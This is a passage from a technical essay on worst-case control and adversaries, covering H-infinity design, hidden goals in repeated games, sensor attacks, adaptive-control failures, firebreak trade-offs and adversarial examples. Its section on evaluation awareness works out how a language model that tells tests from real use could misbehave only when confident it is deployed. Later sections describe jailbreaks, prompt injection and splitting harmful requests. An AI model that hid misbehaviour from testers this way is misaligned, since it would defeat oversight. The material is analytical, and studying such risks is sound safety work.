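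The opponent is a modelling tool, so it has to cover the dangers that matter without making the controller uselessly cautious. The economist Kenneth Kasa limits the actions of his "evil agent" to prevent excessive pessimism. Hansen and colleagues limit the opponent to models that would be hard to tell apart from the original using a finite amount of data. In their continuous-time setting, the opponent can change the economy's average drift but not the size of the random shocks. This limit is reasonable for honest modelling errors, but it excludes a real saboteur who could make the shocks larger.

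To describe the process, a worst-case model must also predict what the process will do. A zero-sum model of the builder predicts sabotage on every job. If the builder drifts every time, that prediction is always wrong, although the owner's guarantee still holds. Starr and Ho make a similar point about minimax players, who probably do much better than their worst case because their rivals have their own objectives.

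Another way to test the description is to announce a policy in advance. If the controller does better by announcing it, the opponent is not zero-sum, because a player in a zero-sum game never gains by revealing its strategy. In Hansen and Sargent (2004), *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, the malevolent agent can even commit to a complete plan at the start without changing the outcome, which they attribute to the game being zero-sum. But if the homeowner commits to strict control before work begins, the ordinary builder complies and the homeowner gets 5, compared with 4 when the builder drifts under loose control.

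## What if the process hides its state or its goals?

In the examples so far, the person balancing the broom knew its exact angle, and the players in the pursuit games could see each other. Real controllers rely on instruments whose readings contain errors, and a process with goals may have a reason to tamper with the instruments or conceal what it wants.

### An honest but noisy sensor

Suppose the controller no longer sees the lean x itself, only a reading

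y = x + n

where n is sensor noise. Doyle and colleagues put this noise in the same list of disturbances as the draught. The imagined opponent chooses both and pays γ² for each unit of energy in either. It can therefore use the noise to hide a lean that the draught is causing.

The control equation stays as it was. Its solution P still says how much the opponent can gain from a lean of x, namely Px². The second Riccati equation, for estimation, says how cheaply the opponent can build up a lean while the reading stays at zero, which requires n = −x at every moment. For the broom this equation is

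(1 − 1/γ²)S² − 2S − 1 = 0

and a hidden lean of x costs the opponent γ²x²/S, after subtracting the damage the lean does while hidden. The equation has the same form as the one for P only because the broom's numbers are so simple, so here S equals P.

The coupling condition compares the two amounts. The controller can hold the ratio below γ only if hiding a lean costs the opponent more than the lean can earn afterwards:

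Px² < γ²x²/S, or PS < γ²

With many state variables, P and S are matrices, and Doyle and colleagues require the largest eigenvalue of PS to be below γ².

| Attenuation level γ | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P and S** | 3.10 | 2.67 | 2.55 |
| **Opponent's net cost of hiding a lean of 1** | 1.29 | 3.37 | 6.27 |
| **Most it can gain afterwards** | 3.10 | 2.67 | 2.55 |
| **Can a controller meet this level?** | No | Yes | Yes |

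The lowest workable γ is now 1 + √3, or about 2.73, whereas it was 1 when the controller measured the lean exactly. Each Riccati equation alone has a suitable solution for any γ above 1, so as γ falls, the coupling condition fails first. Doyle and colleagues expect this in most problems.

The resulting controller keeps a running estimate of the lean and corrects it towards each new reading. An ordinary average-case controller does the same, but it updates its estimate between readings as if there were no draught, while the H-infinity controller includes the worst-case draught. At γ = 4, that draught is 0.16 times the estimated lean. The H-infinity controller also gives the sensor more weight, correcting its estimate at 4.30 times the gap between reading and estimate, compared with 2.41 times for the ordinary controller.

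The guarantee still assumes that the noise has finite energy and that the opponent is penalized for that energy. Without the penalty, the opponent could hide any lean, and no controller could keep the broom up. The penalty is reasonable for a sensor's random errors, but it makes much less sense for someone who can rewrite the reading, because a large false value may be no harder to type than a small one.

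### When an intruder can change the readings

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) studies linear models of processes such as power grids and water networks, in which an intruder faces no penalty for hiding. The intruder knows the whole model and the full state, has unlimited computing power, and can alter a particular set of state variables and measurements. A monitor receives the measurements and has to decide whether anything is wrong.

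An intrusion is undetectable if the measurements match those of some undisturbed run, which may have started from a different state. A monitor applies a fixed calculation to the measurements, so one that raised an alarm during the intrusion would also raise a false alarm during the undisturbed run.

It is harder to work out when such a match exists. In the broom example, suppose there is no draught and one sensor reads the lean exactly. Once the monitor has allowed for the hand's own pushes, an undisturbed lean can only grow as e^t, so any push by an intruder shows up as a departure from that curve. But if the intruder controls the sensor, the reading may have nothing to do with the lean, and no analysis of it can reveal the push. A second sensor that the intruder can't reach would solve this problem.

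Pasqualetti and colleagues compare three kinds of monitor:

- A static monitor checks whether the readings at one moment are consistent with each other. It can't detect any intrusion that alters only the state.
- A dynamic monitor also checks whether the readings change over time as the model says they should. It detects more, possibly with fewer sensors.
- An active monitor adds a test signal that the intruder doesn't know. This can expose an intruder who plays back old recordings, because the recordings don't contain the response to the signal.

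The test signal doesn't help against the worst intrusions, though. In a linear process, the signal adds the same response to the measurements with or without the intrusion, so two runs whose measurements match without the signal still match with it. This is true even if the signal is kept secret.

Identifying which components an intruder controls is harder than detecting an intrusion. Intrusions on two different sets of k components may produce the same readings, and the difference between them is then an undetectable intrusion on at most 2k components. To reliably identify any k compromised components, a monitor must therefore be able to detect any intrusion on up to 2k components. In a companion paper, Pasqualetti and colleagues design monitors for both detection and identification.

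An intruder's interference may go unnoticed if it resembles ordinary noise. A worst-case controller is partly protected, because an undetected intrusion threatens its guarantee only if it goes outside the admissible set, for example by corrupting a sensor that the designer assumed was trustworthy.

Few opponents know and control as much as this intruder. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012), by Teixeira and colleagues, classifies adversaries by what they know about the system beforehand, what data they can read while it runs, and what they can alter. Their prior knowledge can cover the process, the controller, the detector, or any combination of these. The table applies this classification to some of the opponents described so far.

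| Opponent | Prior knowledge | Can read | Can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Draught** | None | Nothing | Push on the broom |
| **Tenant with a lamp** | When the heating stops | Room temperature | Window and thermometer reading |
| **Go adversary** | Rules of Go | The board and KataGo's evaluations | Its own moves |
| **Pasqualetti's intruder** | Full model | Full state | Chosen states and measurements |

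These columns extend the idea of an information pattern, because a player's knowledge now depends partly on which channels it can reach. They don't describe the opponent's goals.

### A goal worth concealing

In the 1960s, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated games in which only one player knows the payoffs. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) surveys the theory and gives an example that fits a process with a hidden goal.

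Suppose a night porter steals bottles for a buyer who wants only wine or only whisky. The owner considers the two equally likely. Each night the owner can lock either the wine cellar or the whisky cellar, and the porter tries one door without knowing which is locked. If he gets into the cellar his buyer cares about, he gains 1 and the owner loses 1. A camera shows the owner which door the porter tried, but nobody counts the bottles until the end of the year.

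| | Wine cellar open | Whisky cellar open |
|---|---|---|
| **Porter tries wine** | 1 if he wants wine, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| **Porter tries whisky** | 0 | 1 if he wants whisky, otherwise 0 |

The payoff matrix is diag(1, 0) if he wants wine and diag(0, 1) if he wants whisky. If he goes straight for the right cellar, it is open half the time, so he gains 1/2 on average. But the owner then learns his goal from the camera and locks that cellar every night from then on. If he chooses a door by tossing a coin, he picks the right one half the time and finds it open half of those times. He gains only 1/4 per night, but he can continue indefinitely because the recordings don't reveal what he wants.

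| Porter's total gain after | 1 night | 2 nights | 10 nights | 100 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses his knowledge at once** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Never uses it** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| **Uses it only on the last night** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 25.25 |

Of these three strategies, waiting until the last night is best for a porter who knows when the game will end. He behaves the same way for the first 99 nights whichever drink he wants, so even a perfect analysis of the recordings would not predict what he does on the hundredth. The extra gain is small when averaged over many nights. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, shows that in any game of this type, the average over n rounds exceeds the long-run value by at most a constant divided by √n.

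The camera still halves the owner's losses, even though the owner never learns what the porter wants. Without it, the porter could try the right door every night and gain 1/2 each time. Because of the camera, he has to spend half his nights on the wrong door to keep his secret.

Concealment isn't always the porter's best policy, but it is in this game. Let p be the probability the owner assigns to the porter wanting wine, and let u(p) = p(1 − p) be the porter's gain per night if he acts as if he didn't know either. If he acts on his knowledge, some actions raise p and others lower it, but its average has to stay at its starting value. For example, he could move p from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4. That would reduce his later gains from 0.25 to about 0.19 per night, and full disclosure would reduce them to zero.

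Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value is always the best average of u that the informed player can reach by splitting the opponent's belief in this way. Renault describes another game where full secrecy and full disclosure both yield zero. The informed player does best by revealing just enough to move the opponent's belief to 1/4 or 3/4, which yields 1 per round.

These results depend on details that a real controller may not be able to determine. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* shows that the game generally has no value if the informed player is unsure what the opponent believes. The payoff each side can guarantee then depends on who has to commit first. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) found that the value may also not exist when the players care about a long-run outcome other than the average. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete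 Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces the uninformed player with a series of short-lived ones. If each one sees all past actions, nothing changes, but if the records are imperfect, the informed player can sometimes gain more.

### Hiding a destination

The porter's game offers the same choices every night, but in a differential game the state changes, so the disadvantage of concealment changes during play. For example, a thief is walking towards a wall 10 metres away. A guard stands at the midpoint of the wall, 3 metres from each of its two doors. The thief walks at 1 metre per second and the guard at half that speed, so the guard needs 6 seconds to reach either door.

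If the thief heads directly for one door, the walk takes 10.4 seconds, and the guard can see the destination from the start and get there first. If the thief walks straight ahead for 6 metres and only then turns, the door is 5 metres away and the guard has 5 seconds' notice, which isn't enough. The detour adds only 0.6 seconds to the thief's walk. The guard could instead guess early, but would be wrong half the time.

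*Differential games with asymmetric information* (Cardaliaguet, 2006 preprint, published 2007) gives a general theory of games in which chance picks the payoff from a finite list, each player learns only part of the result, and both see what the other does. A player who uses private information therefore reveals some of it. Cardaliaguet proved that the game has a value under Isaacs' condition if the players may randomise and each reacts with some small delay. But unlike in Aumann and Maschler's theorem, one can't find that value by solving the game without private information and then splitting beliefs.

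Later work addresses how to calculate the strategies. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024) proves that the game also has a value when the players must keep the state within set limits, and approximates that value by working backwards from the end. In *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025), the informed player prepares a separate strategy for each possible goal. The uninformed player finds its strategy by solving for its worst case in a second, "dual" game that has no hidden information. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (2025) notes that the informed player may have to manipulate beliefs at several points in a differential game, whereas in repeated games it does so only in the first round.

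All of these methods give the controller a list of possible goals and a probability for each. They don't help if the actual goal isn't on the list, as when a guard has never considered that the thief might want the window.

### Testing a process that can tell it is being tested

Engineers often start without a model of a process, so they build one by system identification. They apply known inputs, record the outputs, and choose the parameters that fit best. The process may be noisy and its parameters may drift, but the method assumes that the process doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it.

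A tenant can break this assumption. In the first thermostat example, suppose the landlord collects data for a week, and the tenant notices and keeps the window shut. Gentle heating then gives the smaller error, so the landlord chooses it. After the landlord leaves, the tenant opens the window and the error is 5 degrees, although strong heating would have limited it to 3. More data from the test week would only make the landlord more confident in the wrong choice.

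A similar problem affects tests of AI models. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this ability by asking models directly. It does not measure the separate propensity to think about being tested and act on the conclusion, because methods for measuring that are still immature.

In a 2025 benchmark that *EvalDetectBench* summarises, nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents.

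Some models also recognise what a test is for. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify transcripts of alignment tests and often understood the tests' exact purpose. It also cites a 2024 case in which an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, remarked unprompted during an information-retrieval task that it might be undergoing a test.

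Other experiments look inside the models. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can distinguish test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models separate the two better, following a power law, although it covered only a few model families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open-weight models from four families and found that all six internally distinguish tests from real use, at some layers of the network. It separately measured whether a model mentions the distinction and whether the distinction influences what it writes. If a model doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't detected one.

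A model that distinguishes tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.95 could hide its misbehaviour from testers by misbehaving only when it is very confident that the use is real. Suppose its suspicion scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width. If it misbehaved whenever real use seemed more likely than a test, with the cut-off halfway between the curves, it would mistake about 12 per cent of tests for real use and would almost certainly misbehave in at least one of 50 independent tests. With a stricter cut-off, it could misbehave in 8 per cent of real uses and only one test in 10,000. Like the porter, it would pass up most of its opportunities in order to protect its secret.

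None of these measurements shows that any model has such a plan, because a model could detect that it is being tested without having one. The strongest evidence that this awareness affects behaviour comes from Anthropic experiments cited in *EvalDetectBench*. When researchers strengthened or removed the internal patterns associated with being tested, the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. Test results may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in real use. But a model could behave better in tests without any such plan, because test prompts resemble training examples in which it learned to be careful.

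Researchers could check an AI model for goals in the same way as the tenant, by keeping every sign of a test the same and changing only what the model is told will happen if it passes. If its behaviour changed with those consequences, that would be evidence of a goal. If it responded only to the signs, its behaviour could equally be a habit.

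## When does the bound on the disturbance fail?

A process can defeat a worst-case guarantee without hiding anything if it acts outside the admissible set, for example by pushing harder than the designer allowed for. How likely this is depends on what the bound limits and how the designer chose its value.

### Energy, magnitude and rate

Suppose an electric motor, rather than a draught, is pushing the broom over. The motor's torque is proportional to the current in its windings, so any limit on the current also limits the push. The supply voltage is 12 volts, the windings have a resistance of 1 ohm, and their inductance, which opposes changes in current, is 1 millihenry. If the motor is barely turning, these numbers give three kinds of bound:

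- **Magnitude.** Twelve volts can't drive more than 12 amps through 1 ohm, so the torque has a maximum.
- **Rate.** Starting from zero, the current can rise by at most 12,000 amps per second, so the motor needs at least a millisecond to reach full torque.
- **Energy.** The windings turn electrical energy into heat at a rate equal to the current squared times the resistance. A battery that holds 36,000 joules can therefore supply 10 amps for six minutes. This limits ∫i² dt, where i is the current, which is the same kind of energy that H-infinity control uses.

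A rocket engine has a maximum thrust, which is a magnitude bound. Its fuel tank also limits the integral of thrust over time, not of thrust squared.

None of the three bounds implies the others. A draught of strength 0.1 that never stops has a small magnitude but infinite energy. A gust of strength 100 that lasts a ten-thousandth of a time unit has an energy of only 1. A draught that can grow by 0.1 per time unit, with no other limit, can match a hand that pushes with strength 1 after ten time units and overpower it after that. An engineer can look up all three limits for a motor on its data sheet, and they hold regardless of what the motor's operator wants.

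### A hand with limited strength

When the hand could push with strength up to 1 and the draught with strength up to 0.4, the broom was safe at leans of up to 0.6. If the draught can push with strength up to W, the same calculation gives a safe set of leans up to 1 − W. The table also shows how long an upright broom takes to reach a lean of 1 if the draught pushes steadily one way and the hand pushes back as hard as it can.

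| Strongest draught, W | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit of the safe set** | 0.5 | 0.1 | No safe lean | No safe lean |
| **Time an upright broom lasts** | Forever | Forever | 2.4 | 1.1 |

At W = 0.9, the guarantee still lasts forever, but only if the broom starts nearly upright. If the designer has underestimated the draught and it can reach 1.1, no starting position is safe.

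In theory, a bound on energy gain has no such sudden failure. If a controller holds the ratio of output to disturbance to 2, doubling the disturbance at most doubles the bound on the output. But this guarantee assumes that the controller can always push harder. Against a steady draught of strength w, the H-infinity controller designed for γ = 2 settles at a push of 1.48w, which the limited hand can supply only while w is below 0.68. At 0.67 the lean settles at 0.32, and at 0.68 the broom falls. A controller that pushed at full strength at much smaller leans could have kept the broom up against draughts of almost 1.

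Limiting the draught's total energy to E, but not its strength, doesn't remove the cliff either. The push that topples the broom with the least energy is 2(1 − x), which is twice the hand's strength when the broom is upright and less as it leans. The lean then grows at the rate 1 − x, and toppling the broom from a starting lean x takes energy 2(1 − x)². The broom is therefore safe at leans up to 1 − √(E/2), which is 0.5 for E = 0.5. Above E = 2, even an upright broom can fall.

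### Two controllers that failed outside their assumptions

By the 1970s, engineers had a standard average-case design for processes with noisy sensors, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator. It estimates the state and applies the best gain to the estimate. When a controller can measure the whole state, the best gain leaves a safety margin, so the loop stays stable even if the control action is half or twice as strong as the model predicts. For example, the ordinary broom controller has a gain of 2.41, and half of that is still more than the 1 needed for stability.

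Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margin remains when the controller has to estimate the state. The entire abstract reads "There are none." His counterexample has two state variables and one sensor. The control action reaches the process multiplied by m, which the designer believes is 1. The estimator believes this too, so it misjudges the effect of every action. The loop can be stable only if

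m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight on deviations and σ is the strength of the random disturbance that the designer assumes. If both are 1, a control action 5.6 per cent too strong makes the loop unstable. If both are 1,000, an excess of 0.09 per cent is enough. Raising these two settings made the controller more sensitive to errors in this example, although designers often raised them to make it less sensitive. The controller was optimal for the noise in its model, but the model did not allow for an error in m. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design.

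Adaptive controllers adjust their own gains as they run, which seems to avoid this problem. Around 1980, several research groups proved that such controllers were stable, assuming that the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the process. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) simulated a case where that assumption is wrong. The designer's model was 2/(s + 1), a process that settles in a few seconds. The true process also contained a much faster, heavily damped part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). This part hardly affects slow signals, but at 16.1 radians per second the two parts together delay a sine wave by half a cycle, so a correction arrives with the wrong sign.

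| Command to the controller | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t** | None | Unstable |
| **0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t** | None | No instability seen |
| **2** | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| **2** | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable after a slow drift |
| **0** | Constant 3.0 | Unstable after a longer drift |

The gains drift because the rule that adjusts them multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the result over time. If a disturbance a sin ωt gets into both, their product is a² sin² ωt, which averages a²/2 rather than zero, so a gain keeps growing until the fast part of the process makes the loop unstable. A disturbance one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long, but Rohrs and colleagues stress that it still causes a failure if it lasts long enough. No magnitude bound above zero would therefore have prevented failure in these controllers.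 In a second simulated process with a less damped fast part, a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t was enough to cause failure.

In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström explained that a constant command contains too little information to determine two gains. The pairs of gains that work equally well form a line, and a disturbance can push the controller along it. He recommended checking how informative the signals are and, when they contain too little information, adding a test signal or switching the adaptation off. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that test signals could help but warned that the tolerable error might still be extremely small. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, later presented a solution for linear processes whose states the controller can measure, which keeps the adaptive gain inside a fixed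 boundary.

### Robust yet fragile

Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson later argued in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that such failures follow a general pattern, in which systems tuned to perform well against expected disturbances become extremely sensitive to unexpected ones and to flaws in their own design. Their main example is a forest on a grid. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it, so the designer leaves some cells empty as firebreaks, mostly where sparks are likely. On a 32-by-32 grid, the best layouts still had trees on more than 90 per cent of the cells after an average fire. But a single tree growing in a firebreak can let the fire through.

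A strip of forest one kilometre long shows the trade-off. The designer can divide it into 16 plots, and a spark burns the whole plot it lands in. Nine sparks in ten land in the western half. The table gives the average length burned by one spark, ignoring firebreak width. The last column gives the length burned when an arsonist who knows the layout picks the largest plot.

| Plots in the west and east | Sparks as expected | Sparks mostly in the east | Arsonist |
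|---|---|---|---|
| **12 and 4** | 50 m | 117 m | 125 m |
| **10 and 6** | 53 m | 80 m | 83 m |
| **8 and 8** | 62.5 m | 62.5 m | 62.5 m |

The first layout is the best of the three for the expected sparks and the worst in both other cases. The arsonist can exploit this by lighting fires in a different place, without using more matches than the designer expected.

One possible reply is that a designer can accept a slightly worse expected result to guard against other disturbances. In the table, moving two firebreaks loses 3 metres in the expected case but saves 37 if the sparks move east. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, studied a designer who gives extra weight to very large fires. On a 128-by-128 grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate risk aversion and to 0.888 with stronger aversion, while the largest fires became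 much rarer. They only conjecture that the same designs would cope better with misplaced sparks or gaps in firebreaks, and they note that caution could reduce yield more in other models. Carlson and Doyle also accept that a designer can give up some yield for protection against further dangers. But the designer still has to think of those dangers, or at least give up yield for a safety margin without knowing what it will protect against.

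Some kinds of system may have a firmer limit. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, report that networks with linear dynamics can't have both the best possible performance and the greatest possible robustness to changes in their connections. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, add that complexity that exists to make a system robust can also make it fragile in new ways. The adaptive controllers are an example, since the mechanism meant to cope with an unknown process also made them unstable.

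### A bound for images

Machine learning researchers have studied a bounded opponent of their own. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may get it wrong after an attacker makes changes too small for a person to notice. In the usual formulation, the attacker receives an image x with correct label y and chooses a change δ to

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L measures the classifier's error and the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. For example, the rule may let the attacker alter each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, which is a magnitude bound.

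Many small changes can have a large effect if an attacker coordinates them. Suppose a classifier adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker can change each value by at most about 0.031. If the attacker changes every value by the maximum and chooses each sign to do the most damage, the total shifts by about 4.7. Changes of the same size with random signs typically shift it by about 0.01.

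The norm gave researchers a common test and let them prove guarantees for some classifiers, but robustness was still difficult to measure. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later work found to be weaker than reported.

Their main objection is that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within the norm bound. They identified more than fifty papers that used these rules, but couldn't find a compelling case of a real system where the attacker needed an indistinguishable change. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can design an image from scratch. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could calculate a subtle pattern of stickers, but knocking the sign over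 would be easier. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend the norm bound as a necessary but insufficient test. A classifier that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who can make any change. But they say that robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of research, and that language models have made the problem harder to define.

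### No agreed bound for text

With images, the bound on the norm of the disturbance keeps the correct label the same. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier should change its label, so this isn't a successful attack. A jailbreak is a text that gets a language model to produce harmful output despite its safeguards. That output is unacceptable whatever the input was, so the attacker has no original text to stay close to. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model.

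The same is true of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The attacker can hide them in harmless-looking text or spread them over several exchanges. The worst case is also harder to search for. Automated methods found the strongest attacks on image classifiers, but human experts often do better than these methods at attacking language models.

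Researchers could impose a bound, for instance by letting the attacker add only a short prefix. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^94 prefixes of 20 tokens, too many to check. A real attacker could also write a longer prefix. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that studying unrestricted attackers is progress because it deals with the real security problem. But they want researchers who seek scientific understanding to work on narrow, well-defined problems, because otherwise those researchers can't tell whether defences are improving.

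An attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers, so a limit on each answer doesn't limit what the attacker learns. This weakens another reply, that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context.

### Budgets in place of a norm

The difficulty is greater when the disturbance is the behaviour of an AI agent. An H-infinity guarantee is useful because it ensures that a small disturbance has only a small effect. In software, changing one character can turn a £100 payment into a £900 payment, or make a command delete a company's records instead of a temporary folder. An agent's output can be measured by counting its characters, messages or actions, but the damage per unit can be enormous.

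Actions also don't add and scale as forces do, since half of a command may do nothing or something quite different from the whole command. And while a motor has to supply the energy for its own push, an email can set off work by people and machines that have their own energy supplies. You can therefore tell very little about what an agent can do from how much power its computer uses.

A designer can still limit the agent's time, compute, money and permissions. Gilmer and colleagues' classification of attackers includes a similar limit, the number of times an attacker may query a system. They also note that a fallible malware detector can be useful if it relies on features that are hard for an attacker to change.

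A prepaid card with £100 on it bounds the agent's direct spending exactly, and in a unit its owner cares about. Time and compute budgets bound only how much the agent can do. To turn them into a bound on harm, the designer needs a second number. If the agent can take at most N actions, and no action can add more than D to the damage, then

total damage ≤ N × D

Sixty actions that can each lose at most £10 can together lose at most £600. But if any one of them could publish the customer database, D is at least the cost of that leak, and reducing N from 60 to 6 doesn't help much. D also has to allow for combinations of actions. Reading a password or sending an email may do no harm on its own, but an agent that can do both could email the password to a stranger.

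A compute budget can easily be too high. The first Go adversary needed only 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, so a limit of 1 per cent would have looked strict but would not have stopped it. The total budget also grows with the number of agents, so ten copies with £100 each can spend £1,000.

Permissions keep D small. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete records, however many actions it takes, unless it can extend its own permissions.

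## When is the set of possible actions not known?

A language model can produce only sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the actions of an AI agent are in one sense limited, although people often describe them as open-ended. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, there are about 10^470 possible commands of 100 tokens, and a program could in principle print them all. The designer's difficulty is that nobody knows what most of those commands would do.

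Let S be the set of token sequences and F(s) the effect of sequence s on the world. For a controller with rule u*, the worst case is the largest value of J(u*, F(s)) over all s in S. Knowing S isn't enough to find this maximum, because F depends on every program, machine and person that a command reaches. F also changes over time. A command that does nothing now may delete a database after somebody installs a new tool.

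*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) makes a similar distinction between potential and actual actions. In a video game, the potential actions are all combinations of inputs the machine can register, and the actual actions are the few that have an appreciable effect on the game. A first-time player may know about the arrow keys but be unaware that the game also responds to eye movements in front of the webcam.

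The general process from the H-infinity example, x' = Ax + Bu + Dw, separates three things a designer may not know:

- **Actions.** The designer has left out some values of w. A landlord knows that the tenant can reach the thermometer, but hasn't thought of the lamp.
- **Channels.** The matrix D, which says where the disturbance enters, lacks a column. The landlord thinks the tenant can affect the room only through the window, but the boiler is behind an unlocked cellar door.
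- **Dynamics.** The numbers in the matrices are wrong. The landlord knows that the tenant opens the window, but not how fast the room cools.

Robust control can handle unknown dynamics if the engineer can bound the error. Limiting the size of w does not help when D is missing a column, because the calculation omits that input's effects. An engineer can answer all three questions about a motor attached to a broom by reading the data sheet and looking at the shaft, but with a software agent, a single command can raise all three.

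### Players who see different games

Standard game theory assumes that all players are playing the same game. In 1977, Peter Bennett introduced hypergames, in which each player has its own version of the game. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) defines a hypergame as H = (N, {Gᵢ}), where N is the set of players and Gᵢ is the game as player i sees it. Each Gᵢ includes a list Aᵢⱼ of the actions that player i thinks player j has. If player j has an action that isn't on the list, player i may face what hypergame theorists call a strategic surprise.

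The classic example is the fall of France in 1940, which *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) discusses as a case of misaligned perceptions. French commanders expected the main German attack through Belgium, or possibly against the fortified Maginot Line. They defended the wooded Ardennes only thinly, and the German tanks came through there. The table gives invented French losses from 0 to 10, although hypergame analysts usually rank outcomes instead of scoring them.

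| | Maginot Line | Belgium | Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most troops in the north** | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| **Large central reserve** | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The French saw a game with only the first two columns. In that game, putting most troops in the north is the minimax choice and guarantees a loss of at most 3. The German game had all three columns. There the same choice risks a loss of 10, twice as much as the alternative, so the guarantee could fail even if the French had calculated it correctly.

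In a first-level hypergame, at least one player misperceives the game and nobody is aware of this. In a second-level hypergame, one player knows what another misperceives. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception (Technical Report)* (2021) uses a second-level hypergame to plan deception by a player whose opponent does not know all of that player's actions. Using a hidden action can reveal it, so the player has a reason to save it for when it matters most.

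A misperception can also last when nobody is trying to maintain it. According to *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018), players have no reason to revise their view of the game as long as everyone does what the others expect. If the Germans had attacked through Belgium, as the French expected, the French would have learned nothing about the Ardennes. Similarly, a controller that has run for years without an incident may have faced only the actions its designer listed.

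Hypergames explain how a worst-case calculation can go wrong, but they don't correct it, because whoever writes down the hypergame has to fill in every player's list of actions. A historian can do so afterwards, and so can the player with the hidden action. A French general in 1939 could have added the third column only if he had already thought of the action it represents.

### Knowing that the list is incomplete

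Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo (2006) developed games with unawareness, which describe the game as each player sees it at each point in play. A player can be aware that an opponent has moves the player hasn't thought of. The model represents these unknown moves with a "virtual" move, and someone has to supply its payoffs.

In the French table, the virtual move would be a column headed "something else". If the general assigns it the worst possible loss, 10, under both plans, both plans have a maximum loss of 10 and minimax can't choose between them. If he guesses a loss of 4 under both, he still puts most of his troops in the north and now expects to lose at most 4. That limit is only as reliable as his guess, which in 1940 would have been far too low.

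Another approach is to look for the missing actions. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of step-by-step choice, in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. In the version by Halpern and colleagues, the decision-maker starts with an incomplete list of actions and has an added "explore" action, whose only possible effect is to reveal a new one. D(j, t) is the probability that attempt t succeeds if j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. It may rise with t, as when someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has fewer places left to try, or fall, as when a mathematician looking for a proof begins to doubt that one exists.

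Whether the decision-maker can learn to play nearly as well as someone who knows every action generally depends on the sum

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …

If this sum grows without limit, near-optimal play is learnable. If it converges and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play, because the chance that all t attempts fail stays above a fixed positive value as t grows. That chance is the product of the factors 1 − D. The table shows the chance that the one missing action has still not been found.

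| Chance of success on attempt t | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/(t + 1)²** | 75% | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.05% |
| **1/(t + 1)** | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
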